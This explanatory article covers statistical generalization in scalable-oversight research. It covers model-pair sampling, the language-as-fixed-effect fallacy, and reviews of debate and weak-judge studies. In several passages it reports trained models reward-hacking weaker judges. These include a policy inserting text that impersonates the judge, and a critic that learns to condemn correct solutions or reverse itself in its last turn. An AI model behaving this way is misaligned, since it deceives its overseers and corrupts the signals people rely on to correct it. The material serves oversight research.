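# Drawing general conclusions from a handful of model pairs in AI oversight research

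## Oversight experiments and what counts as one observation

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for the supervisor to check directly. Researchers mostly use a weaker language model to stand in for the supervisor and a stronger one for the system under supervision. They choose tasks with known answers so that they can check the supervisor's verdicts.

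An overseer is a model that judges, monitors or supplies training labels for another model, called the overseen model. A model pair is one particular overseer combined with one particular overseen model, and swapping their roles gives a different pair. A typical study tries an oversight method on a handful of pairs, scores each pair on a hundred or a thousand test questions, and draws a conclusion about models in general. How well the evidence supports that conclusion depends on whether one counts each question or each pair as a single observation.

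### One experiment, step by step

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked whether hearing a critic helps a weak judge label a stronger model's answers. In one of their pairs, the overseen model is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the overseer is the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. The tasks are 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning in which the solver must reproduce a hidden grid exactly. Working alone, Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles and Flash 12.5%, so Flash can't just solve each puzzle itself and compare its answer with Pro's.

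Pro proposes a solution and argues for it. A critic says whether it agrees and argues for its own view. Flash reads the exchange and labels the solution correct or incorrect. Each puzzle scored this way is one task item. The researchers check Flash's labels against the known correct grids and summarize the results with macro-F1, which is the average of separate scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

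That score means little alone, since Flash might have done as well with no critic. So Elasky and colleagues ran the same puzzles without the critic and subtracted that result from the debate score. Debate scored 14.0 points higher. This difference is the pair effect, which is the change an oversight method makes for one pair, compared with a stated baseline and averaged over task items (here the score is macro-F1, which is computed over the whole set instead of averaged over items). For another pair, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B as judge, the same comparison on programming problems gave 1.4 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

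In debate, models argue against each other before a judge, in the hope that the judge can verify a flaw it would not have found on its own. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer with no opponent, and the judge decides. In critique, a model lists the faults in a piece of work and the overseer uses the list when grading, which carries some risk because critics also invent faults. In weak-to-strong training, the overseer is a weaker model that labels examples. Researchers train the stronger model on those labels and measure how much of its ability it shows despite errors in the labels. With model-judged rewards, the overseer's verdicts are the reward in reinforcement learning, so a judge that endorses wrong answers trains the other model to give more of them.

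The term "consultancy" covers several baselines. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) distinguishes single consultancy, in which the consultant argues for an assigned side that is right half of the time, from double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each side but neither consultant sees the other's. Subtracting the double consultancy result from the debate result measures what refutation adds, while subtracting the single consultancy result also includes the benefit of showing the judge both cases. In Elasky and colleagues' version, the consultant argues for an answer it produced itself, so the baseline is not weakened by assigning the consultant to defend wrong answers. Readers can't interpret a pair effect of 14 points without knowing which of these baselines the researchers subtracted.

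### What could have come out differently

If someone reran the Gemini comparison, the 14.0 would change because language models produce text by random sampling. Pro can write a different argument for the same puzzle, and Flash can reach a different verdict on the same argument. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which arises because a test contains only one of many possible sets of questions. Wang compared pairs of models on the same tests, with no oversight involved, and found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise. On the mathematics test MATH500, it was about twice as large. Averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction noise, and adding questions reduces both.

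Neither remedy touches the variation that comes from the choice of models. Some overseers may profit from a debate more than others, whoever is debating; a change of judge alone can shrink debate's benefit. Some overseen models may argue in ways that help any judge. And a combination can have an effect of its own, if, say, a judge follows arguments from its own model family unusually well. For overseer j and overseen model k, one can write the true pair effect as

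θ(j,k) = μ + o(j) + m(k) + c(j,k)

where μ is the average over the whole population of pairs, o(j) is the overseer's departure from it, m(k) the overseen model's, and c(j,k) whatever is peculiar to the combination. (In a regression on raw item scores, statisticians fit these departures as random slopes.) The measured effect is θ(j,k) plus noise from items and from sampling. The between-pair spread, written τ, is the standard deviation of the true pair effects across the population. If the three departures vary independently, τ² is the sum of their variances.

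In an invented example, a laboratory compares debate with consultancy on 1,000 items for pair A. Debate turns a wrong verdict into a right one on 180 items, does the reverse on 100, and changes nothing on the other 720, so the pair effect is +8.0 points. The standard error is the typical distance between this estimate and the value it would settle on with unlimited items. For an average, it equals the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences divided by the square root of the number of items, here 0.523/√1000, or about 1.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95% of repetitions. The laboratory then runs the same test on three more pairs.

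| Pair (invented) | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Pair effect | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 100 | +8.0 | 1.7 | +4.8 to +11.2 |
| B | 150 | 140 | +1.0 | 1.7 | −2.3 to +4.3 |
| C | 220 | 70 | +15.0 | 1.6 | +11.8 to +18.2 |
| D | 110 | 150 | −4.0 | 1.6 | −7.2 to −0.8 |

A researcher who had stopped after pair A would have had a precise and correct result for that pair, but would not have known that debate makes pair D worse. All 1,000 items in the first row involve the same two models, so they don't show how much the effect changes when the models change. Using 10,000 items would narrow pair A's interval to roughly 7.0 to 9.0 but would have the same limitation.

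The first row holds 1,000 observations for a claim about pair A, but only one for a claim about models in general. Suppose that τ is 8 points. The effect measured on one pair then typically differs from the population average μ by √(8² + 1.7²), or 8.2 points. Testing infinitely many items on that pair would reduce this error only to 8.0 points.

### The same mistake with words

Psychologists ran into this problem decades ago with samples of words rather than models. Edmund Coleman raised it in 1964, and Herbert Clark named it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman. Suppose people do a task, such as spelling, equally well with nouns and verbs. One experimenter believes nouns are easier. She picks some nouns and verbs at random, gives the same words to all her participants,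 and finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns. A colleague who believes the opposite picks other words and finds a significant advantage for verbs.

Both experimenters were honest and calculated correctly. Her nouns happened to be slightly easier than her verbs, and because every participant saw the same words, each additional participant made this chance difference look more certain. Both experimenters' results are true of their own word lists, but their conclusions about nouns and verbs in general are wrong.

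A factor is called fixed when the conclusion concerns only the levels tested, and random when those levels stand for a larger population. The two experimenters treated participants as random and words as fixed, but their conclusions required both to be random. Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* proposes treating a factor as random if researchers could replace its levels in a replication without changing the research question. For example, recruiting new volunteers for a study of reaction times doesn't change its research question, so participants are a random factor. Yarkoni grants that the choice is pragmatic and depends on which idealization is closer to the truth.

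Researchers could avoid the fallacy by limiting their conclusions to the stimuli they tested, but few would want to. In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) ask the reader to choose between two titles for a brain-imaging paper, one reporting a stronger response to nouns than to verbs and the other a stronger response to "chair," "house" and "tree" than to "run," "pay" and "speak." Coleman had earlier written that many language studies "have little scientific point" if their conclusions apply only to the words used.

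Treating sampled items or participants as fixed can produce many false findings. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no true effect and found that the standard tests could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Yarkoni simulated 20 experiments on the same population, each with 20 new participants, and analyzed them as if participants were fixed. The resulting intervals were so narrow that most of the other experiments' estimates fell well outside each one.

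Westfall and colleagues also showed which designs overstate effects most. With moderate variation between stimuli, 16 participants and 64 stimuli, using a statistical model that accounted for the stimuli reduced the standardized effect by 17% on average. With 64 participants and 16 stimuli, the reduction was 67%. Adding data on the factor that was already well sampled made the overstatement worse. An oversight study with a thousand items and five pairs resembles the second design, but the size of its overstatement depends on τ, which can't be estimated from brain-imaging simulations.

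Psycholinguists addressed this problem with the mixed-effects model, a regression that includes both fixed and random factors. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies it to language models in a re-evaluation of the mathematics benchmark GSM-Symbolic.

The argument about words applies to model pairs with one adjustment. Each word is either a noun or a verb, so differences in difficulty between words affect the comparison directly. A model pair usually goes through both debate and consultancy, so a judge that is good at everything raises both scores and leaves the difference between them unchanged. τ is the variation in that difference across pairs. If debate helped every pair by the same amount, τ would be zero and one pair would be enough.

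Under Yarkoni's criterion, the overseer is a random factor if a second laboratory's repeat of the ARC-AGI-2 experiment with a different judge would be considered a replication. But a company that wants to know whether Gemini 3 Flash should grade Gemini 3.1 Pro in its own pipeline is asking about two fixed models, so measuring that single pair well is enough.

### Counting mangoes with GPT-4

Ball and colleagues applied Clark's argument to GPT-4, then a leading model. Their percentages don't show how well current models count, but the design is still instructive. They generated random lists made up of the words "mango" and "peach" and asked GPT-4 how many times "mango" appeared, using 500 new lists for each condition. On ten-word lists, GPT-4 was right 89.0% of the time, with a textbook margin of error of 2.7 points. Putting the list before the question instead of after it raised accuracy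 to 96.6%. On twenty-word lists, the same change raised accuracy from 48.2% to 76.2%, while replacing the words with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered it to 29.6%.

Other changes had effects that human performance would not predict. Attaching a person's name to each number raised GPT-4's accuracy at finding the median of 21 numbers from 35.9% to 65.6%, but cut its accuracy at sorting them from 88.3% to 15.0%. Ball and colleagues concluded that the usual margin of error is only a lower bound, because it accounts for the sampling of lists but not for any of the experimenter's other choices.

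The researchers varied the prompts and inputs and kept the model fixed. An appendix repeats the counting task on GPT-3.5 and on compressed versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, but it analyzes each model separately and reports only that wording and content matter there too. Comparing the four models on lists of fifteen words gives a further result. The last column is calculated by subtraction from the published percentages.

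| Model | Question before list | List before question | Effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 61.2% | 88.6% | +27.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 55.6% | −6.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.0% | 35.6% | +21.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.4% | 2.6% | −8.8 |

The standard errors of these differences, calculated from the same figures, are between about 1.6 and 3.1 points, so sampling noise explains little of the disagreement. Llama's drop is clear, though GPT-3.5's is borderline (p = 0.054). Someone who tested only GPT-4 could have concluded that language models count better when the list comes first, however many lists they used. This experiment compares prompts on single models, so it isn't direct evidence about oversight, but its real data have the same structure as the invented table above.

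### What item-level error bars cover

The standard guidance on uncertainty in language-model testing concerns test questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions and derives error bars from that assumption. Miller recommends reporting a standard error with every score. When questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, the standard error has to account for their similarity; on the reading test DROP, the corrected standard error was about three times the naive one. When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends analyzing the difference on each question, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty. Asking each question more than once also reduces the variance. In Miller's worked example, a second answer per question cuts it by a third, and no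 number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Under plausible assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time took 969 questions, so Miller advises that new tests contain at least 1,000.

All of this applies to a single model pair. A researcher can subtract the consultancy score from the debate score item by item, group related items, and calculate beforehand how many items are needed to detect an effect of a given size for that pair. Researchers who skip these steps risk mistaking noise in the questions for a property of debate. However, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars based on the central limit theorem, as Miller's are, give inadequate estimates of uncertainty below a few hundred items. ARC-AGI-2's 120 puzzles fall in that range.

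Miller's variance has components for the choice of questions and the randomness of answers, but none for the choice of models. Mandujano Reyes (2026) makes this explicit in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* by deriving Miller's paired formula, and under a matching assumption the clustered one, as special cases of a regression in which questions are random and the language model is fixed. That specification is right for a leaderboard, whose readers want to know whether one named model beats another. The significance tests of Elasky and colleagues also treat the models as fixed, resampling debate rounds within each pair. A small p-value in these tests is evidence that the effect would hold on new puzzles, but adding puzzles can't show whether it would hold with a new judge.

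*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) also recommends analyzing item-by-item differences, partly because the inference then rests on the many items rather than the few models. If a study has fewer than five independent models, it advises treating the results as essentially descriptive and not generalizing beyond the models tested.

Treating models as a random effect does not make up for having only a few of them. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of memory errors in six models, includes a re-analysis that treats the six as a sample from a broader population. Model identity accounted for about 36% of the variance in one kind of error, on the regression's underlying scale, but the paper acknowledges that six models allow the between-model variance to be estimated only with "substantial imprecision." The re-analysis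 also let the models differ only in their overall error rate, and assumed that the experimental manipulation had the same effect, on that scale, in every model. For a claim about an oversight method, that assumption is the one that most needs testing.

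## How published studies choose and report model pairs

Researchers have tested oversight on small sets of models since the studies that introduced the field's methods. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which introduced weak-to-strong training, Burns and colleagues took their pairs from a single model family. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues varied the strength of the models that argued. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which lowered the judges' accuracy because half of the consultants were defending a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues also hid the source text from the judge, so their debaters had something to reveal. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues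 found mixed results for debate where the judge had all the information the debaters had.

### From one pair to a grid

Some recent studies use a single model pair. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one Gemini model on the verdicts of one smaller Gemini model. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with one Qwen model and two judges, and got a less reassuring result.

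A more common design holds one side constant and varies the other. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini as the judge throughout and varied the models arguing before it: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. On 100 grade-school math problems, it measured how much better a model scores with the judge when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for a false one. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, depending on the format, compared with 1.24 for the judge answering alone and 0.28 to 0.37 for consultancy.

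Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that letting the judge question a consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate, and add in parentheses that this may hold only for GPT-4o-mini. Because GPT-4o-mini is the judge in all five configurations, adding more debaters would not show whether the weakness comes from consultancy or from this judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instead used Claude Opus 4.5 as every debater and varied the judge. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as judge from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (p = 0.068).

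Other researchers stay within a model family. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, train several weak models and combine their predictions to label data for a stronger one. In their main results, Qwen2.5-3B supervises Qwen2.5-7B. They test other sizes on Pythia, an older family, because it has many models between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Models in a family usually have similar architectures and training data, so comparisons across sizes are easier to interpret. But every Pythia pair also shares whatever is peculiar to Pythia, so ten such pairs are weaker evidence about models in general than ten unrelated pairs. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge*, also pair models from the same family, such as Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, but they do this in several families.

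Papers that start with one model family often add another as a check. *Critique-RL* (2025), which trains models to criticize solutions to math problems, has appendices with results for Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. These models represent fewer than three independent families, since the DeepSeek model is a Qwen model trained further on DeepSeek's outputs. Success in one extra family shows that the method doesn't work only in the original one, but it provides little evidence about how often the method fails. If a method helped only 60% of pairs, two pairs drawn independently would both show a benefit 36% of the time.

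### A small grid in detail

In a crossed design, researchers combine every overseer with every overseen model. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They had two strong models answer expert-level multiple-choice questions independently and kept the questions on which the models disagreed and one was right. In debate, each model defends its first answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the method they propose, the models look for the exact point on which they differ, and either may adopt the other's answer after each turn. A weak judge then reads the exchange and chooses an answer.

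The grid has two judges and two teams of strong models, so a "pair" here is one judge with one team. For each pair, the advantage of disagreement resolution over debate is the published difference in judge accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the three question sets.

| Judge | GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +1.3 | +19.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +7.3 | +23.1 |

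The abstract reports overall averages of 62.1% against 49.2% and concludes that the method "consistently helps" non-expert models. The 12.9-point average difference is correct, but the effect in each of the four combinations differs from it by more than five points. Changing the team moved the effect by 17 points on average, and changing the judge moved it by about 5.

The judge matters little because the two strong models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Accuracy under disagreement resolution therefore depends almost entirely on whether the team agrees on the correct answer. Testing a third team would show much more about how well the method generalizes than testing a third judge. However, each team had its own set of disagreements, 367 questions for GPT-4o and Claude and 253 for GLM and Kimi, so the 17-point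 difference reflects a change of questions as well as a change of models.

The choice of baseline also matters. Jiang and colleagues also ran double consultancy, which leaves out the exchange between the models. Based on the differences between their averages, disagreement resolution was 13.0 points better than this baseline with GLM and Kimi, but 2.8 points worse with GPT-4o and Claude. Researchers who tested only one of these pairs would have made the opposite recommendation from researchers who tested only the other.

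Studies that cover more model pairs often leave out some combinations. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports three of the four combinations of two trained models and two judges. Among other things, it measures how often the judge produces ties, giving different answers the same reward, which leaves training with nothing to learn from. With Qwen2.5-3B as judge, asking for a critique before the verdict produced the fewest ties for both trained models, in both medicine and science. With gpt-oss-20B as judge, asking for the verdict first produced the fewest, although in medicine the formats were within about a point of each other. The reversal is only suggestive because these are single training runs, but a study with one judge could not have found it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, ran 12 of the 16 combinations of two small Qwen models and eight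 judges, and warns that intervals computed over the 12 are too narrow because the combinations share models.

### Nine studies side by side

The table covers experiments from 2025 and 2026 on debate, model-judged rewards and weak-to-strong training. It includes only studies that report which models filled each role. Because this is a convenience sample, the share of studies with a given design is not a reliable estimate of that share in the field. Counts refer to the main experiments.

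| Study | Overseers | Overseen models | Pairs run | Families | Stated reason for the choice | Unit behind the error bars | Scope of the headline claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | 1 | 3 | 3 (5 with tool variants) | GPT judge; Claude and DeepSeek debaters | Weaker judge; cost and research credits | None in the results table | Debate, in a "demonstrative" test |
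| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | 192 people | 1 | 192 people with 1 model | GPT-4 | Model known to be right on 75% of the questions | Participant, in the sample-size calculation | Human evaluators |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 2 Qwen, several Pythia | 1 Qwen, several Pythia | 1 in the main results, several Pythia | Qwen2.5; Pythia | Range of sizes, for Pythia | None in the main results table | Weak-to-strong training |
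| Jiang and colleagues | 2 | 2 teams of 2 | 4 | GPT and Gemma judges; GPT–Claude and GLM–Kimi teams | Judges weaker than teams; one closed team, one open | Bootstrap within each condition | "Non-expert models" |
| Carro and colleagues | 8, plus 507 people | 1 | 8 | Six families of judges; Claude debater | Debater ahead of judges on leaderboards | Judgment | People and weaker language models |
| Kenton and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1 | Gemini | Imitates an older model overseeing its successor | Sampled answer, pooled over runs | "An LLM," with the two models named |
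| Wells and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 2 | Llama and Qwen judges; Qwen debater | One weaker judge, one equal to the debater | None (one training seed) | Early progress report |
| *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* | 2 | 2 | 3 of 4 | Qwen and gpt-oss judges; Qwen policies | None given with the results | None for tie rates (one seed) | Language-model judges on open-ended tasks |
| Wang | 8 | 2 | 12 of 16 | Qwen, Llama and OLMo judges; Qwen policies | Similar capability gaps with different judges | Training run; pair, for correlations | The 12 pairs tested |

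Most of the stated reasons amount to one requirement, that the overseer be weaker than the model it oversees. This excludes many pairs but still leaves a great many eligible, and the papers seldom explain how they chose the few they used. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues are unusually frank, saying that most of their choices depended on cost and on which models they could get research credits for.

Recchia and colleagues calculated in advance that 192 participants would give them an 85% chance of detecting a small effect. They treated participants as a random factor, as psychologists normally do. But they tested only one overseen model, gpt-4-0613, and did no similar calculation to choose the number of models. When researchers use models instead of people as judges, they tend to skip this planning, although the same question of how many judges are enough still applies.

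The wording of abstracts varies more than the designs do. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models against their own judgments on grade-school math. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed at 0.20. Zhou concludes in the abstract that judging without a reference answer fails "structurally," because a judge scores plausibility instead of correctness, and cites the use of three training seeds as support. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, so three seeds show that the result wasn't an accident of one run with these models. The structural explanation may be right, but it is an argument about mechanism, and repeating the same training can't test it on other models.

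### Two debate experiments with different endings

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied what happens when a model trains on the verdicts of a weaker one. The model being trained, or policy, is in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge is a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the baseline, the policy solves a competition-style math problem, the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct, and the reward is the share of favorable votes. In debate, a second copy of the policy criticizes the solution before the vote, and the critic's reward is one minus the solver's. Both roles train the same weights. A separate run rewards the solver for matching the known answer, which gives a rough ceiling.

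The baseline policy learned reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal. It began to insert text that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of solutions contained such text when training was 30% complete. Reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts grew less accurate. With a critic present, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7% on held-out problems, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and a ceiling of 77.3% from training on known answers. Debate thus recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between baseline and ceiling, or about 45%.

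Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct in much the same way, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Accuracy rose during training, and debate outperformed the single-player baseline. But the critic learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not they were right, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In the longer of two formats, the critic endorsed a solution at first, then condemned it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

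Both experiments found that debate improved accuracy, but the judge stayed fairly reliable in one and deteriorated in the other. The experiments differ in many known ways.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B; separately, the Qwen model itself |
| Families | Same | Different for the weak judge |
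| Ability at the start | Policy slightly below the judge | Policy above the weak judge |
| Problems | Private set, similar to the AIME contest | Harder part of the public MATH set |
| Room for improvement | Considerable | Little, without limits on reasoning |
| Reasoning length | Long hidden reasoning | At most 768 tokens |
| Question put to the judge | Is the final answer correct? | Is the proposed solution valid? |
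| Form of the verdict | Share of eight votes | Three-way decision |
| Critic's length | Limit of 50, 100 or 150 words | No comparable word limit |
| Last word | Critic in the main format, solver in a longer one | Critic in both formats |
| Weights trained | All | Not all |
| Learning algorithm | Proprietary | Standard policy gradient |
| Runs | 3 baseline, 4 debate, 1 ceiling | One seed per format in the main plots |
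| Measure of judge quality | Correlation of verdicts with the truth | Share of verdicts that match the truth |

Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model had nearly mastered its problems before training, which they think led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by restricting its reasoning. Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their game, because the critic earns nothing for honesty and speaks last, and they expect the same trouble with other models. Either explanation could be right. Complaints about an incomplete proof may also sway a judge more easily when the judge is asked whether a solution is valid than when asked only about the final answer. More than a dozen candidate causes, alone or in combination, could explain the one difference in outcome, so the two results can't show whether the models, the problems or the rules were responsible.

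Evidence from within each project narrows this down a little. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that without the length limit their critic hacked the judge too, and accuracy collapsed. The models stayed the same, so the limit is a leading candidate explanation. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in the Qwen experiment the critic fooled the judge and accuracy still rose. Wells and colleagues changed only the judge. When the Qwen model judged its own debates, the same deterioration was slower and less extreme, so a stronger judge helped but did not remove the problem.

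Swapping the set-ups would be more informative. Running the DeepMind rules on the Qwen and Llama models, and the other rules on the Gemini models, would give four results instead of two. Those results would show whether the judge's decline depends on the models or the rules, but not whether either pair is typical.

### What the probability of 0.9987 refers to

Kenton and colleagues give a probability of 0.9987 that debate has a higher peak accuracy than the baseline. For each run, they found the training step that did best on held-out problems and collected the answers from around that step. They pooled these answers across the three baseline runs and, separately, across the four debate runs. They used the number of correct answers in each pool to compute a probability distribution for the true accuracy. They then drew 100,000 values from each distribution and counted how often the debate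 value was higher.

The pool sizes inferred from the published bounds are roughly 6,500 answers for debate and 9,600 for the baseline. These sizes give the 2.1-point difference a standard error of about 0.7 points, which reproduces the published probability. This calculation treats every answer as an independent observation. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that answers to the same problem resemble each other, so the published probability is overconfident. It would be about 0.93 if the correct standard error were twice as large, and about 0.84 if it were three times as large.

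Pooling also ignores the uncertainty that comes from variation between runs. The four debate runs differ in word limit or prompt, and Kenton and colleagues report that they behaved alike, but the calculation would give the same answer if all the debate data had come from one lucky run. The debate runs also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, to keep the two-player training stable. The three baseline runs differ only in their seeds, so they can't be used to work out how much of the benefit comes from slower learning. Finally, the comparison is between peaks, and the researchers needed the correct answers to locate them. Someone without those answers might train past the peak, where the baseline does much worse. Kenton and colleagues rightly consider debate's stability more important than the 2.1 points.

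The probability therefore applies only to these two models, these problems and these training recipes. Calculating it for a different pair requires an assumption about the between-pair spread τ. If pair effects follow a normal distribution and nothing else is known about their average, the standard deviation of the prediction is √(0.7² + 2τ²), because the tested pair and the new one each depart from that average. The probability that debate raises the new pair's peak is about 91% if τ is 1 point, 77% if it is 2 points and 64% if it is 4 points. These calculations are illustrative, and an experiment with one pair provides no information about which value of τ is right.

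### Why researchers test so few pairs

When the judge's verdicts are the reward, every additional judge requires a new training run. Wells and colleagues estimated about $250 for a run of 100 steps with their 30-billion-parameter model, which uses only part of its parameters for each token. Crossing five policies with five judges, two training methods and three seeds would take 150 runs, or $37,500 at that price, not including reruns for prompt changes or mistakes. Larger models cost more, and Kenton and colleagues found that debate takes more steps than the baseline to reach its peak.

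When no model is trained, a strong model can write a debate once and any number of weak judges can read it. Adding judges therefore takes less compute than adding debaters, even when the debater contributes more than the judge to the spread between pairs, as in Jiang and colleagues' grid. This saving disappears in forms of consultancy where the judge asks questions, because each judge then needs its own conversation.

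Gould and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, tried a substitute for training that takes less compute. They sample up to 20 solutions and keep the one that does best with the judge, which imitates the pressure of training without changing any weights. This let them use two debaters, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and various weaker open-weight models. They limited the number of questions instead. One of their main plots uses ten programming problems, and they describe small accuracy gains in it as not statistically significant.

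Researchers can't always buy the access they need. Once a company retires a hosted model, nobody can pair an old judge with a new partner or repeat a surprising result. Outside researchers also can't rerun the DeepMind experiment exactly, because its problem set and learning algorithm are proprietary. They have to replace both at once, and probably the models too. If their result differs, the difference will have the same long list of possible causes as one between the Gemini and Qwen experiments.

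## Deciding which models a claim is about

Suppose an outside group repeats DeepMind's debate experiment with other models and finds that debate makes the judge worse. That finding counts against the original claim if the claim was about language models in general, but results from other models can't contradict a claim about only one Gemini policy and one Gemini judge.

Yarkoni illustrates the choice with an old joke. An astronomer on a train in Scotland sees a black sheep and concludes that Scottish sheep are black. A physicist replies that only some of them are. A mathematician says only that Scotland has a field containing a sheep that is black on at least one side. Yarkoni calls the astronomer's approach "fast" generalization, in which researchers assume that a finding holds in all similar situations until someone finds an exception. In "slow" generalization, they assume that it holds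 only in conditions very like those tested, and widen the claim as evidence comes in.

### Five kinds of claim

The table lists five claims about debate, from the narrowest to the widest.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Debate raises accuracy for at least one pair | One pair with a clear effect, after allowing for the number of pairs tried |
| Named pairs | Debate raises accuracy for pairs A, B and C | Enough task items and repeated runs for each pair |
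| Average | Debate raises accuracy on average for pairs of a described kind | Several pairs of that kind, chosen without regard to their results, and an interval that includes variation between pairs |
| New pairs | Debate will raise accuracy for most new pairs of that kind | An estimate of the between-pair spread τ, or correct predictions for held-out pairs |
| Mechanism | Debate raises accuracy wherever the critic can find errors that the judge misses | Experiments that change the proposed cause, and predictions that would fail if the cause were wrong |

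A claim about the average effect of debate can be true even if debate harms many of the pairs it covers. If the true effects across pairs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the share of pairs that benefit is Φ(μ/τ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With an average benefit of 2 points and a standard deviation of 8, about 60% of pairs benefit. For 90% to benefit with the same standard deviation, the average would have to be at least 1.28 times as large as the standard deviation, or about 10 points.

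Even a claim about named pairs needs more than a large number of questions, because the results can depend on how the answer options are labeled. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes a study in which GPT models seemed to have human-like moral preferences. Many of those preferences reversed when other researchers relabeled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)." Lin's general rule is that stronger claims need more evidence and must also meet the requirements of weaker ones. A researcher who wants to predict the effect on new pairs therefore still has to measure it properly on the pairs at hand.

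König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define effects in a way that makes the narrow claim the starting point. They write ψ for a training recipe, meaning everything controllable about how a model is trained, including architecture, data and random seeds. The effect of a treatment a on an outcome y is then

E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

which is the expected outcome with the treatment minus the expected outcome without it, for that one recipe. Whether the effect is similar for another recipe ψ′ is a separate question, called external validity.

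König and colleagues review evidence that predictions carry over better from small models to large ones than from one training recipe to another. One group accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But several groups found that such predictions hold only while the mix of training data stays the same. Most of this evidence concerns how well models predict text, which improves smoothly with scale. A judge's response to a debate may not change as smoothly. Still, the evidence suggests that success at three sizes within one family is better evidence about a fourth size than about another family. König and colleagues add that researchers can't confirm even the prediction about size without an experiment at the larger scale.

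### When one pair is enough

One model pair can prove that something is possible. Wells, Velja and colleagues found that a Qwen critic had learned to persuade a Llama judge to reject correct solutions, which shows that debate training can make a judge less reliable. This refutes any claim that debate training always keeps judges reliable, but not a claim that it usually does, or does on average.

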